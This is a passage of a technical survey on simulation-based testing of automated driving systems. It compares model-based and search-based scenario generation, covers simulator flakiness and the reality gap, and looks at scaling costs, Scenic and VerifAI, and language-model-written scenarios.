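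*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes the next edition, in which CRAG won again against two search-based tools. By then it had become a hybrid that used combinatorial testing to choose the general configuration of a road and search to choose its exact shape. The organisers added the spread of failures across clusters to the diversity score.

| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Diversity, DAVE-2 |
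|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 |

On BeamNG.AI, OptAngle found four times as many failures as CRAG, but OptAngle's failures were the least varied, even though its search also optimised for diversity. The braking study showed the same pattern. CRAG did best overall because of its results on DAVE-2; on BeamNG.AI, AmbieGenVAE was slightly ahead of it.

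The competitions compare complete tools, which differ in much more than their selection method. For example, CRAG describes a road by lengths and curvatures, while OptAngle uses the angles between short segments, and either choice could affect how often a car leaves its lane. Isolating the effect of combinatorial coverage would require a version of CRAG that chooses its configurations at random, which neither competition included.

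Later competitions changed the task. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), entrants selected tests from an existing collection. In *ICST Tool Competition 2026* and *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), the task was to order existing tests to reveal failures early. The SBFT contest had one entrant, which failed to process 86% of the test suites but beat random ordering on the rest. All the tests came from three generators, at least two of them genetic algorithms, so these contests do not compare models with search.

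### The missing comparison for complete driving systems

No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to compare tests generated from a behavioural model with tests found by search on a complete driving system. EvoMBT comes closest, but its state machine describes roads without traffic, and the system under test only had to stay in its lane. VIVAS tested complete driving agents, but without a search baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether it found many or few crashes for its computing time.

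A useful comparison should also exclude crashes that the ego vehicle could not have avoided and group the rest by cause. Otherwise, a search could score higher by repeating one easy collision than VIVAS does by producing a particular sequence of moves that the search rarely reaches. The comparison should include the model checker's running time in the computing budget and separately report the hours engineers spend on the traffic model or on tuning the search.

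## Repeatability of simulators and their match with the road

Almost all the failures counted so far happened in a simulator. How much they prove depends on whether a concrete scenario has the same outcome when repeated, whether it has that outcome in another simulator, and whether a real car would behave the same way. These questions are separate because a simulator with wrong tyre physics can repeat its error exactly, and two simulators can share a mistake.

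### Where the errors come from

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it can mislead testers. It can give them false confidence when the simulator misses failures that would occur on the road, and false alarms when the simulator produces failures that would not.

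A simulator can misrepresent the vehicle's physics, such as tyre grip and braking delay, or produce camera images and lidar points that differ from real ones. Simulated drivers and pedestrians may move in ways that real people do not. Timing may also differ, because the driving software may run on a different computer from the one in the car and receive its data at slightly different moments. These errors affect model-derived tests and search equally, and they add to anything lost between an abstract model and the simulator, as in VIVAS.

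Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish flakiness, in which repeated runs of one concrete scenario end differently, from the reality gap, although flakiness makes the gap harder to measure. Real tests also vary from run to run, so a perfectly repeatable simulator is not necessarily realistic.

### How often verdicts change

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random tests for five combinations of simulator, driving system and type of test, and ran each test ten times. They used 1,000 tests per combination, but only 100 for Transfuser because each of its runs took 12 minutes. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

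| Driving system and simulator | Staying in lane | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in driver, CARLA | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot, CARLA | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser, CARLA | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG, empty one-lane roads | 1% | – | – | – |

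The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the content of the tests can matter more than the choice of simulator. The 2023 tool competition used the setup in the last row, which suggests that flakiness had little effect on its BeamNG.AI results.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios from the CARLA Leaderboard ten times each with TF++, one of the agents in the VIVAS experiment. In 40 of them (31%), the number of violations differed between runs. These 40 can include scenarios that failed in every run, because a run with two collisions counts as different from a run with one. In one scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA's sensor reported between zero and five collisions. In another, the car met a second vehicle at a four-way stop and,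 depending on the run, crossed safely, hit it, got stuck, or got stuck and then caused several collisions.

The same study found no differences between repeated runs of 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, where even the vehicles' paths were identical. However, the driving system and scenarios also differed from those in the CARLA tests, which used an old release. Newer CARLA releases are claimed to be more repeatable.

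Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several causes of differences between repeated runs. Simulators run many tasks in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary. Rounding makes the sum of several decimal numbers depend on the order in which they are added, and a tiny difference in position can grow until a car reaches a junction a moment too late. Code that uses the computer's clock instead of simulated time behaves differently on a slower machine. CARLA also relies on a game engine, and such engines may be designed more for fast graphics than for repeatability.

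### What flakiness does to each approach

A search tends to select scenarios that looked dangerous by chance. Suppose 20 scenarios are equally dangerous, with an average smallest TTC of 2.0 seconds, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If the program runs each scenario once, the lowest of the 20 values will be about 1.1 seconds on average. The search will breed from that scenario although it is no more dangerous than the others. Averaging ten runs of each scenario raises the expected lowest value to 1.7 seconds, but takes ten times as long.

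Amini and colleagues instead kept the worst of ten runs. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a failure is possible, but it favours scenarios whose results vary widely. With Pylot, random testing found 19 violations of the safe distance to other cars when it ran each test once and 66 when it ran each test ten times. They report much larger differences for CARLA's built-in driver, such as 122 against 888 for fixed objects. These differences are hard to reconcile with their flakiness rates. If only 16% of tests changed their verdict, most of the 888 must have failed in all ten runs, and running each test once should have found them too.

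A t-way suite needs many repeats in a flaky simulator. In the earlier example, where a combination causes a failure in one run out of five, the tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating the pairwise suite of 978 tests that often would take 13,692 runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) also reports that CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in the scene. A test that should contain two pedestrians may therefore have run with one and still count as covered.

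The VIVAS results need the same caution because each combination of scenario, weather and starting position ran only once per agent. A crash that occurred only on a rainy night may be due more to chance than to the rain.

Random sampling is least affected when a simulator gives different results for the same test. As long as the variation is independent from run to run, it becomes part of the failure rate, and the 3/n bound on that rate still holds for the simulator. Part-X and QUANTIVA lose their guarantees, which depend on repeatable runs.

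Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and left them out of its dataset. This can discard tests that reveal real dangers. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, with streets disappearing under the car. In another test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next, and both runs looked realistic. It would be better to keep such a test and record how often it fails.

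Flakiness also complicates regression testing after software updates, since a test that passed last week and fails today may have failed by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists regression testing among the methods that depend on repeatable simulation. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs can still miss rare variation, because a scenario that fails one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

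### When two simulators disagree

*SimFusion* ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed and a simplified simulator. For the driving system Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated lidar and realistic vehicle physics. The simplified one gave the system the exact positions of obstacles and used a basic formula for the car's motion. For the motion planner FrenetiX, the detailed simulator was BeamNG and the simplified one was CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional.

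The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these scenarios passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both, which is about 4% to 7% of those that failed in at least one. According to the text, the simplified simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error was more common.

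These differences can lead a search to the wrong scenarios. In a cut-in scenario, searches that used only the simplified simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failures that also occurred in CARLA. Searches in CARLA ran about half as many tests and found 129 failures on average.

### MultiSim: one search in several simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use disagreement between simulators to guide the search. Their tool, MultiSim, runs every new test in two simulators and gives it four scores:

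- how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in simulator 1
- the same distance in simulator 2
- the difference between the two distances, which the search tries to reduce
- how much the test differs from earlier ones, which the search tries to increase

A multi-objective genetic algorithm then selects and changes the tests as usual and replaces some of the weaker ones with random tests. A test counts as a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both simulators.

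The tests were roads without other traffic, each described by five angles and five segment lengths. The three lane-keeping systems were DAVE-2, ViT (a vision transformer) and TCP. TCP also receives planned waypoints, and Sorokin and colleagues retrained it for this experiment. A run failed if the car was more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. Each search used two of three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and lasted six hours, or three and a half hours for TCP.

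To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failing roads by curvature and number of turns, took up to three from each group, and ran each road five times in the simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times. They compared their method with a search in one simulator and with "digital siblings", which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then repeats the tests from each search in the other simulator.

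Across the three systems, the share of valid failures was on average 66% higher for MultiSim than for single-simulator search. The paper also gives average shares of 70% for MultiSim, 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator search. These probably describe DAVE-2 alone, because the same figures appear in an earlier version, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, which tested only that system.

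The results depended heavily on which simulators MultiSim combined. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. The table shows the results for BeamNG and Donkey, checked in Udacity. Its last two columns cover a version that skips tests when a trained classifier predicts that the simulators will disagree.

| System | Valid share | Valid failures per search | Valid share with classifier | Valid failures with classifier |
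|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 98.5% | 23.0 | 92.9% | 25.3 |
| ViT | 98.1% | 15.5 | 97.9% | 15.8 |
| TCP | 25.9% | 4.1 | 44.3% | 8.3 |

The classifier raised the number of valid failures by an average of 38%, almost entirely because of TCP.

MultiSim's higher share of valid failures comes partly from how the comparison was set up. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas failures from a single simulator had to recur in two others. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many as the best MultiSim pair, and single-simulator searches found their first one sooner, after 22% to 26% of the time budget compared with 40% for BeamNG and Donkey together. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity together found more valid failures than any single simulator and found the first one earlier. MultiSim's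 more consistent benefit is that engineers waste less time on failures specific to one simulator.

A failure in all three simulators does not prove that the car would fail on the road. Sorokin and colleagues treat it as a sign of a real defect, but they did not test a real car. They noticed that Udacity's car steered less sharply than the others, which may explain why failures from BeamNG and Donkey so often recurred in Udacity. Counting only shared failures works best with simulators of similar quality. In the *SimFusion* experiment, it would have discarded most of the failures that the detailed simulators found.

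### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, carried simulated tests over to a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test track and used the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A formal scenario language set the ranges for three parameters: when the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 seconds). The safety requirement was

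G(distance > 2.5 m)

measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian.

Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures in the parameter space, and two that had passed and lay close only to other passes. They ran these tests 23 times in total with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

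| Prediction from simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
| Safe, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Safe, away from failures | 2 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Simulation was useful for choosing track tests, because five of the six unsafe runs came from the two tests it had marked as unsafe. The percentages are rough. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would be about 24% to 91%, and all 23 runs involved the same intersection and the same kind of conflict.

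The one wrong "safe" prediction was for a test in which the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run. One of the tests chosen as clearly safe had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, and passed every time. Unlike that test, the misjudged one had parameter values close to others that led to failures. A tester who relies only on the score of a single run would miss this warning.

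Real runs also varied. In one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because the equipment required an operator to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

To separate the simulator's errors from such differences, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy had moved in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. On average, the real car's path differed from the simulated paths by 0.9 to 1.4 metres, while the simulated paths differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The reality gap was about four to six times the variation between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The group concluded that the simulator was good enough to find relevant tests but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

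Research since then has concentrated on reducing the gap. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues of work published from 2018 to early 2026, 76% of the studies try to reduce it, mostly by making traffic scenarios or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sensor data measurements alone cannot show whether more realistic images lead to more accurate verdicts.

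Some of these studies put a real car into a partly virtual world. In *Sim-on-Wheels*, which the review includes, a real vehicle with real sensors and controls drives among virtual road users. This avoids errors from simulating the vehicle's physics and allows near-collisions without endangering anyone, although the virtual road users still have to look and move like real ones. Other experiments use model-sized cars, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that success with these does not show that results transfer to full-size vehicles.

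### Simulators learned from real drives

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand from three-dimensional models. A learned simulator gets some or all of its content from recordings. To reconstruct a drive, a program adjusts a three-dimensional model of the scene until images rendered from it match those from the car's cameras. It can then render the street from positions the car never occupied, so the ego vehicle can brake or swerve, which a plain recording does not allow. A tester can also move or remove other vehicles. Other systems learn from recorded traffic how road users behave, or generate new sensor images with diffusion models like those used in AI image generators.

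The published evidence of realism differs as much as the methods. Three examples from the review show the range:

- *LiDARsim* reconstructs streets and vehicles from real recordings to generate artificial lidar data.
- *TrafficRLHF* uses human preferences and real driving data to make simulated traffic more realistic, but stays entirely within simulation.
- *VISTA 2.0* creates sensor data from real drives and includes deployment on a full-size vehicle.

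A close match between simulated and recorded images is easiest to show along the route the recording car drove. But safety tests are most informative when the ego vehicle does something the recording car did not, such as swerving towards the kerb, and the simulator then has to fill in surfaces that no camera saw. Traffic models also have few recorded near-collisions to train on.

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of verdicts like that of Fremont and colleagues. It would test the same driving system in the same situations in the learned simulator and in reality, including situations that end in failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that real-world content in a simulator does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdicts.

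### Stating where a simulation model is valid

No simulation model is accurate under all conditions, so developers should state when each model can be trusted. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, define a model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions under which the model is sufficiently valid. They express this domain as a contract (A, G), where A is an assumption about the conditions and G is a guarantee about accuracy.

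A contract for a braking model, with invented numbers, might be:

- A: dry asphalt, speed up to 20 m/s, deceleration up to 6 m/s²
- G: the simulated stopping distance is within 0.5 metres of the real one

Each test case has a contract too, which gives the conditions it will create and the accuracy it needs. The model is suitable if

A_test ⊆ A_model and G_model ⊆ G_test

In words, the model must be valid under every condition that the test can produce and at least as accurate as the test requires. The braking model is suitable for a test that tolerates an error of 1 metre on dry asphalt at up to 15 m/s and 5 m/s², but not for the same test on a wet road.

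A complete simulation combines models of the vehicle, sensors and traffic, and their combined contract has to satisfy the test's contract. If the camera model is not valid in low sun, an accurate braking model cannot make up for it. Braun and colleagues propose software that selects suitable models for each test automatically, because experts could not do this by hand for thousands of tests. They acknowledge that the calculations require a lot of computation when the contracts involve many variables.

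Checking the contract before the run is not always enough, because the driving system decides how hard the car brakes. Braun and colleagues therefore also derive monitors that check the conditions during the simulation. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² in the example above, the run has left the validity domain, and a crash or near miss in it is weak evidence about what would happen on the road.

With model-based testing, engineers can write many of these limits into the input model as constraints. The monitor matters more in search-based testing, because the search is directed towards high speeds, short gaps and emergency braking, where developers are likely to have the fewest measurements from real cars. A contract cannot make a model accurate, so someone still has to measure real stopping distances to justify the half-metre in the guarantee.

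## Costs, scaling and combined methods

Model-based testing requires building and maintaining the traffic model, solving it, running the simulations and examining the failures, as well as checking where the simulation model is valid. Search-based testing can use a simpler model, often just a list of parameter ranges, but someone has to design the fitness function and tune the search settings. Combined methods reduce some of this work, usually by giving up part of a guarantee.

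### Where the time goes

Papers on test generation usually report computing time but not the hours people spent. Goyal and colleagues describe the VIVAS workflow as fully automated, but the automation starts only after someone has supplied a traffic model, a coverage criterion and a translation between the model and the simulator. The model is short, and the published excerpts of its three modules total about 115 lines. Much of the effort probably went into choosing values, such as the acceleration limits, which the group estimated from the literature. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* calls the burden on users "minimal" but doesn't measure it either.

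A model also needs updating whenever one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, testing an agent that can overtake would require a new ego model in VIVAS, and the model checker would have to generate all 144 scenarios again.

Solving can take from seconds to more than 20 minutes per scenario. RoadLogic plans the other cars' moves with a logic solver, and in six of seven scenario types, simulation took longer than solving. The exception was an overtake in which the slower car had to keep its lane. Bartocci and colleagues say this needed a longer plan with two lane changes. The solver must choose an acceleration and lane for each car in every additional second of the plan.

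Simulation time depends on the driving system as well as the simulator. In the VIVAS experiment, one simulated second took about five seconds of real time with Interfuser and about two with LAV. Tests generated from a model in advance can all run in parallel, so twelve computers would cut 144 hours to 12. A genetic algorithm has to finish one generation before it can produce the next, so a search with a population of five can use at most five simulators at once.

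Tuning a search can take longer than running it. *Concretization* compared eight combinations of algorithm and objectives for its coordinate search, with 300 attempts each. The combination that did best on scenes with up to four vehicles could handle no more than five, while another reached seven, so settings chosen on small problems may not suit larger ones. Such a comparison is far slower when every score requires a driving simulation. Each CoCoMagic search used 500 simulations of about two minutes each, so repeating one setting ten times takes about a week on a single simulator, and comparing eight settings takes about eight weeks.

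The manual fault analysis by Lu and colleagues provides one of the few labour figures available. Two people spent three days on 211 violations, or about 14 minutes of work per violation, assuming eight-hour days. Finding the software defect behind a crash would take longer. On the first braking system that Klück and colleagues tested, search needed about five runs per failure and the pairwise suite about 27. If each run took one minute, search would find a failure every five minutes, and analysing it at that rate would take 14. Grouping duplicate failures would then save more time than speeding up the search.

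### How a behavioural model grows

VIVAS has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible scenarios for two other cars at two moments. The exponent is the number of other cars multiplied by the number of moments, so adding either a third car or a third moment raises the total to 8⁶ = 262,144.

The 1,728 VIVAS runs take 144 to 288 hours in series, or one to two hours for each of the 144 selected scenarios. At that rate, all 262,144 scenarios for three cars would take 30 to 60 years. The table shows how much a tester could save by omitting scenarios that differ only by swapping cars or mirroring left and right.

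| Other cars | All scenarios | Without swaps and mirror images | Machine time for the reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 1,060 | 44 to 88 days |
| 3 | 262,144 | 22,950 | 2.6 to 5.2 years |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 383,640 | 44 to 88 years |

Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024) report how much each reduction achieved in practice in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*. They assigned manoeuvres, such as a left turn from the north, to the ego vehicle and up to three other cars. They kept a scenario only if every other car's path overlapped the ego vehicle's. The table shows the results for a four-way junction with 12 possible manoeuvres.

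| Other cars | All combinations | All paths overlap the ego vehicle's | Without swapped cars | Could be simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 92 | 92 | 56 |
| 2 | 1,728 | 748 | 420 | 124 |
| 3 | 20,736 | 6,332 | 1,460 | 160 |

The group proved that its list of overlapping scenarios is complete, because the algorithm tries every combination and keeps exactly those that meet the criterion. With three other cars, however, only 11% of the distinct scenarios reached the simulator (last column). All cars drove at the same speeds, so in many scenarios two of them would have had to start in the same place. Different speeds could make these scenarios possible.

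### What each reduction does to the coverage claim

A tester can skip symmetrical cases and still count them as covered only if the driving system treats them alike. Swapping two identical cars with identical speeds is safe, but rotating or mirroring a scene can change how the system behaves. The four left turns at the junction have the same geometry, yet Transfuser, the driving agent under test, collided in 39.4% of runs in one direction and 94.8% in another. Babikian and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding buildings and trees.

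The 100% abstract coverage in VIVAS applies only to the selected scenarios, which make up 3.5% of the 4,096. The overlap criterion is easier to defend because everyone who applies it gets the same list. It assumes that a car whose path does not overlap the ego vehicle's adds no danger, but such a car could still hide another from the cameras.

Leaving out scenarios with more cars also removes difficult ones. Transfuser collided in 27.9% of runs with one other car and 66.7% of runs with three. The other cars ignored traffic signals and did not react, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would collide in ordinary traffic.

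Coarser abstraction makes each scenario stand for more situations. If a tester merged the eight cells into four (ahead, behind, left and right), three cars would give 4⁶ = 4,096 scenarios instead of 262,144. Coverage could still reach 100%, but a car slightly ahead on the left would count the same as one slightly behind on the left. VIVAS also divides time into one-second steps, during which a car at top speed moves 12 metres. Goyal and colleagues note that shorter steps would be more precise but take more computation.

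Another remedy is to settle for t-way coverage. Each car's cell at each moment becomes a parameter with eight values. If the model allows every combination, 64 scenarios can include all pairs of values, whether there are two cars or three. A crash that requires two cars to be in particular cells at both moments depends on four values, so the suite may miss it.

### Scenic and VerifAI: searching over a distribution

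Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic as a probability distribution. A tester writes a short program, and the computer draws as many concrete scenes from it as needed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe bumper-to-bumper traffic in about 20 lines. One line of a program might be

Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))

This places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and up to 10 metres to either side, and all positions in that area are equally likely. The car faces along the road unless the program specifies otherwise. The tester can add hard constraints, which every scene must satisfy, and soft ones, which need to hold only with a given probability. The tester can also describe in Scenic how road users behave over time, such as a parked car that pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches.

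Connecting Scenic to a new simulator requires a library of object types and a program that converts scenes into the simulator's format. Testers can reuse both for many scenarios. Unlike VIVAS, Scenic does not list the scenarios, so testers still have to decide which situations to describe.

VerifAI, a testing toolkit that uses Scenic, adds the search. It runs the scenes, checks each run against a requirement in temporal logic and uses the results to choose the next scenes. One of its methods, cross-entropy optimisation, gradually changes the distribution from which scenes are drawn. A simple version, with invented numbers, might divide the range of gaps in a cut-in into four bands, each with a 25% probability. If, after 100 runs, seven of the ten most dangerous runs fall in the band with the shortest gaps, two in the next and one in the third, averaging these shares with the old probabilities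 gives 47.5%, 22.5%, 17.5% and 12.5% for the next round. Every band keeps some probability, so the search can still return to long gaps.

If Scenic draws the scenes independently and the ADS passes all n, the 3/n statistical bound holds for the distribution in the program. It no longer holds once VerifAI samples dangerous scenes more often. The tester can still estimate a failure rate by weighting each failure, as in importance sampling. In the second round above, a failure in the shortest band would count as 25 / 47.5 = 0.53 of a failure. Without such weights, the search produces counterexamples but no estimate of the failure rate. The hard constraints hold in all of these cases.

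Paracosm, another programming interface for driving tests, keeps a coverage measure instead. According to Goyal and colleagues, it reports t-way coverage for discrete parameters, such as the number of lanes, and dispersion for continuous ones. Dispersion is the size of the largest region without a test. Both measures depend only on which tests ran, so they remain valid however the tester chose them.

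### Solving for a scene and searching for its coordinates

Scenic finds coordinates for an abstract scene, such as "car B is to the left of car A and close to it", mainly by drawing positions at random and rejecting those that break a constraint. This becomes slow when there are many constraints, because a random scene rarely satisfies them all.

*Concretization*, an earlier paper from Babikian's group, replaces the random draws with a genetic algorithm. Its fitness function measures how far a scene is from satisfying each relation. If car B should be to the left of car A but lies 20 degrees outside the area that counts as left, the penalty for that relation is 20 degrees. For a distance relation, the penalty is how far the car would have to move. The search succeeds when every penalty is practically zero. It needs no driving simulation.

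Before the search starts, a consistency check looks for contradictions in the specification, though it does not find all of them. It gives every relation one of four values: true, false, unknown or error. If a specification places car B both close to car A and far from it, the check produces an error and the program skips the search for coordinates.

The experiment used maps of a small town in CARLA, a Hungarian test track and part of Budapest. For each map and number of vehicles, the program tried ten specifications ten times each, with a ten-minute limit per attempt.

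- With two vehicles, Scenic was between 13 and 141 times faster, depending on how the researchers expressed the relations in it, but it failed more often.
- With four vehicles, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 56% to 75% of attempts, depending on the map. Its median time was between 29 and 233 seconds. Scenic almost never succeeded.
- With seven vehicles, the best configuration succeeded in 16% of attempts, with a limit of two hours.

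These tests were unusually hard for Scenic because the specifications fixed relations between every pair of vehicles, and Scenic could not express some of those relations. The researchers left those relations out of Scenic's input and accepted only the scenes that happened to satisfy them. The genetic algorithm would have little advantage for a tester who needs a few loosely placed cars.

The search is still sound, meaning that any scene it returns satisfies the whole specification, but it cannot prove that a scene is impossible. The researchers had derived every specification from an existing scene, so each one had a solution, and every failed attempt was a failure of the search. For some four-vehicle scenes, the search may succeed in only about one attempt in ten. At that rate, a tester would need 29 attempts, or almost five hours, for a 95% chance of generating a given scene. Because an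 unsolved scene may still be possible, removing it from the list would inflate the coverage percentage. The search also returns only starting positions, so the tester still has to decide how the vehicles move.

*LeGEND* (2024) applies a related combination to moving traffic. It starts with logical scenarios, which a language model helps to produce, and searches their parameter ranges for dangerous concrete scenarios. The search objectives are small distances between vehicles, interaction with the ego vehicle, and variety. The logical scenarios preserve the intended structure of each test, but the search does not show how much of each range it has covered.

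### Formal specifications and traffic rules

Klischat and Althoff (2020) use optimisation to turn formal specifications into complete scenarios on a given map. Goyal and colleagues liken these specifications to their own abstract scenarios, since both come from a symbolic model. Klischat and Althoff's method works through specifications from an initial scene without a coverage criterion, so it can produce scenarios that fit their specifications but does not measure what share of all possible situations they represent. Goyal and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a coverage criterion to choose the specifications and optimisation to find the trajectories.

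Traffic rules can guide a search if the tester turns them into scores. For a red light, the score could be the time between the car crossing the stop line and the light turning red. Crossing three seconds before the change and crossing 0.2 seconds before it are both legal, but the search would keep the second run because it came closer to a violation. It would then try small changes to that run, such as an earlier red light or a slower car ahead. VioHawk applies the same idea to distances from forbidden areas. If the formula for the score expresses the rule correctly, every violation the search finds is a real breach of the rule in the simulator. A search that finds no violations does not measure coverage or give a failure rate.

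*Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2022) generates tests from traffic rules, using solvers instead of search. A logic solver first chooses the order of events. One rule requires the car that arrives first at an intersection to enter first, and the solver can create a violation by having car 1 arrive before car 2 but enter after it. A second solver then calculates times and speeds. In one example, the cars arrive after 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and car 2 enters after 3.7 seconds, half a second before car 1. If the resulting paths collide, the program tries the next order of events.

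Each new test comes with two certificates, which are trajectories for the ego vehicle. The first passes the test by giving way to every car that has priority, which proves that the test is solvable. The second passes the previous test but fails the new one. Because the new test keeps the previous test's cars and adds more, this shows that fewer trajectories can pass it. In a demonstration, an autopilot passed the first test and failed the second. With the formal safety rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) added, it passed the second and failed the third.

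The solvability certificate addresses false rejection directly by showing that a safe response existed. It holds only in the solvers' model of vehicle motion and only if the other cars keep to their planned paths. Karimi and Duggirala leave the case where other cars react to the ego vehicle for future work. The experiments on rationality also showed that passing the harder test doesn't prove that the autopilot would pass the easier one.

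### Language models as authors of scenario models

Language models could reduce the hours that specialists spend writing models and scenario code. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report that language models can turn plain-language descriptions into runnable tests with much less manual configuration, but do not quantify the saving. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies, most of them about scenario-based testing, and found problems including poor outputs, difficulty with specialised tasks and heavy computing demands. The extra computing time and checking therefore offset some of the labour saved.

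There are no comparable error rates. Zhou and colleagues write that all the earlier reviews they analysed listed validation as a major challenge, because the field has no standard measures of scenario quality. Language models have become much better at writing code since these surveys, so code that doesn't run is probably becoming less of a problem. A useful error rate would also have to count code that runs but describes the wrong situation.

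Different checks catch different errors. A parser rejects invalid code, and a solver can reject a scenario that breaks its physical limits. Zhou and colleagues warn about text that reads well but describes paths no vehicle could drive. A monitor like RoadLogic's can reject a run that does not match the formal description. None of these checks shows whether the description matches what the engineer wanted.

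RoadLogic provides an example, although it did not use a language model. Bartocci and colleagues specified an overtake in which car 1 starts behind car 2, moves to its left, gets ahead and ends in the same lane in front of it. In one run, car 1 never moved back, and car 2 instead changed lanes and ended up behind it. The monitor accepted the run because it met every condition. Someone had to notice the problem before the researchers could fix the specification by requiring car 2 to stay in its lane.

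The same mistake is harder to catch if a language model writes the scenario and the program derives the monitor from it, because the scenario and the monitor then contain the same error. Suppose 5% of 144 such scenarios describe the wrong situation. The monitor could confirm all 144, although about seven of the intended situations never occurred. The solver's guarantee would still hold, but only for the model as written. An engineer could review a random sample, but finding no errors in 20 scenarios would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. For a set this small, reading all 144 descriptions and watching one run of each is safer, and any estimate of the time saved should account for the time this takes.

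## What companies and regulators use

Carmakers and robotaxi operators use parts of both model-based and search-based testing, usually starting from recorded traffic. Much of this work is confidential, so the best evidence comes from a few company papers, one review done inside a carmaker, and the rules that manufacturers must meet.

### One carmaker's view of the research

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a large car company for *From Research to Practice*. They do not name the company, but two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated each question's importance and urgency from 1 to 5. The table shows eight of the 12 questions.

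| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does an end-to-end design change the testing strategy? | 4.4 |
| How can a company argue that it has tested an end-to-end system completely? | 4.4 |
| How can it validate simulators and manage the reality gap? | 4.2 |
| How can it adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
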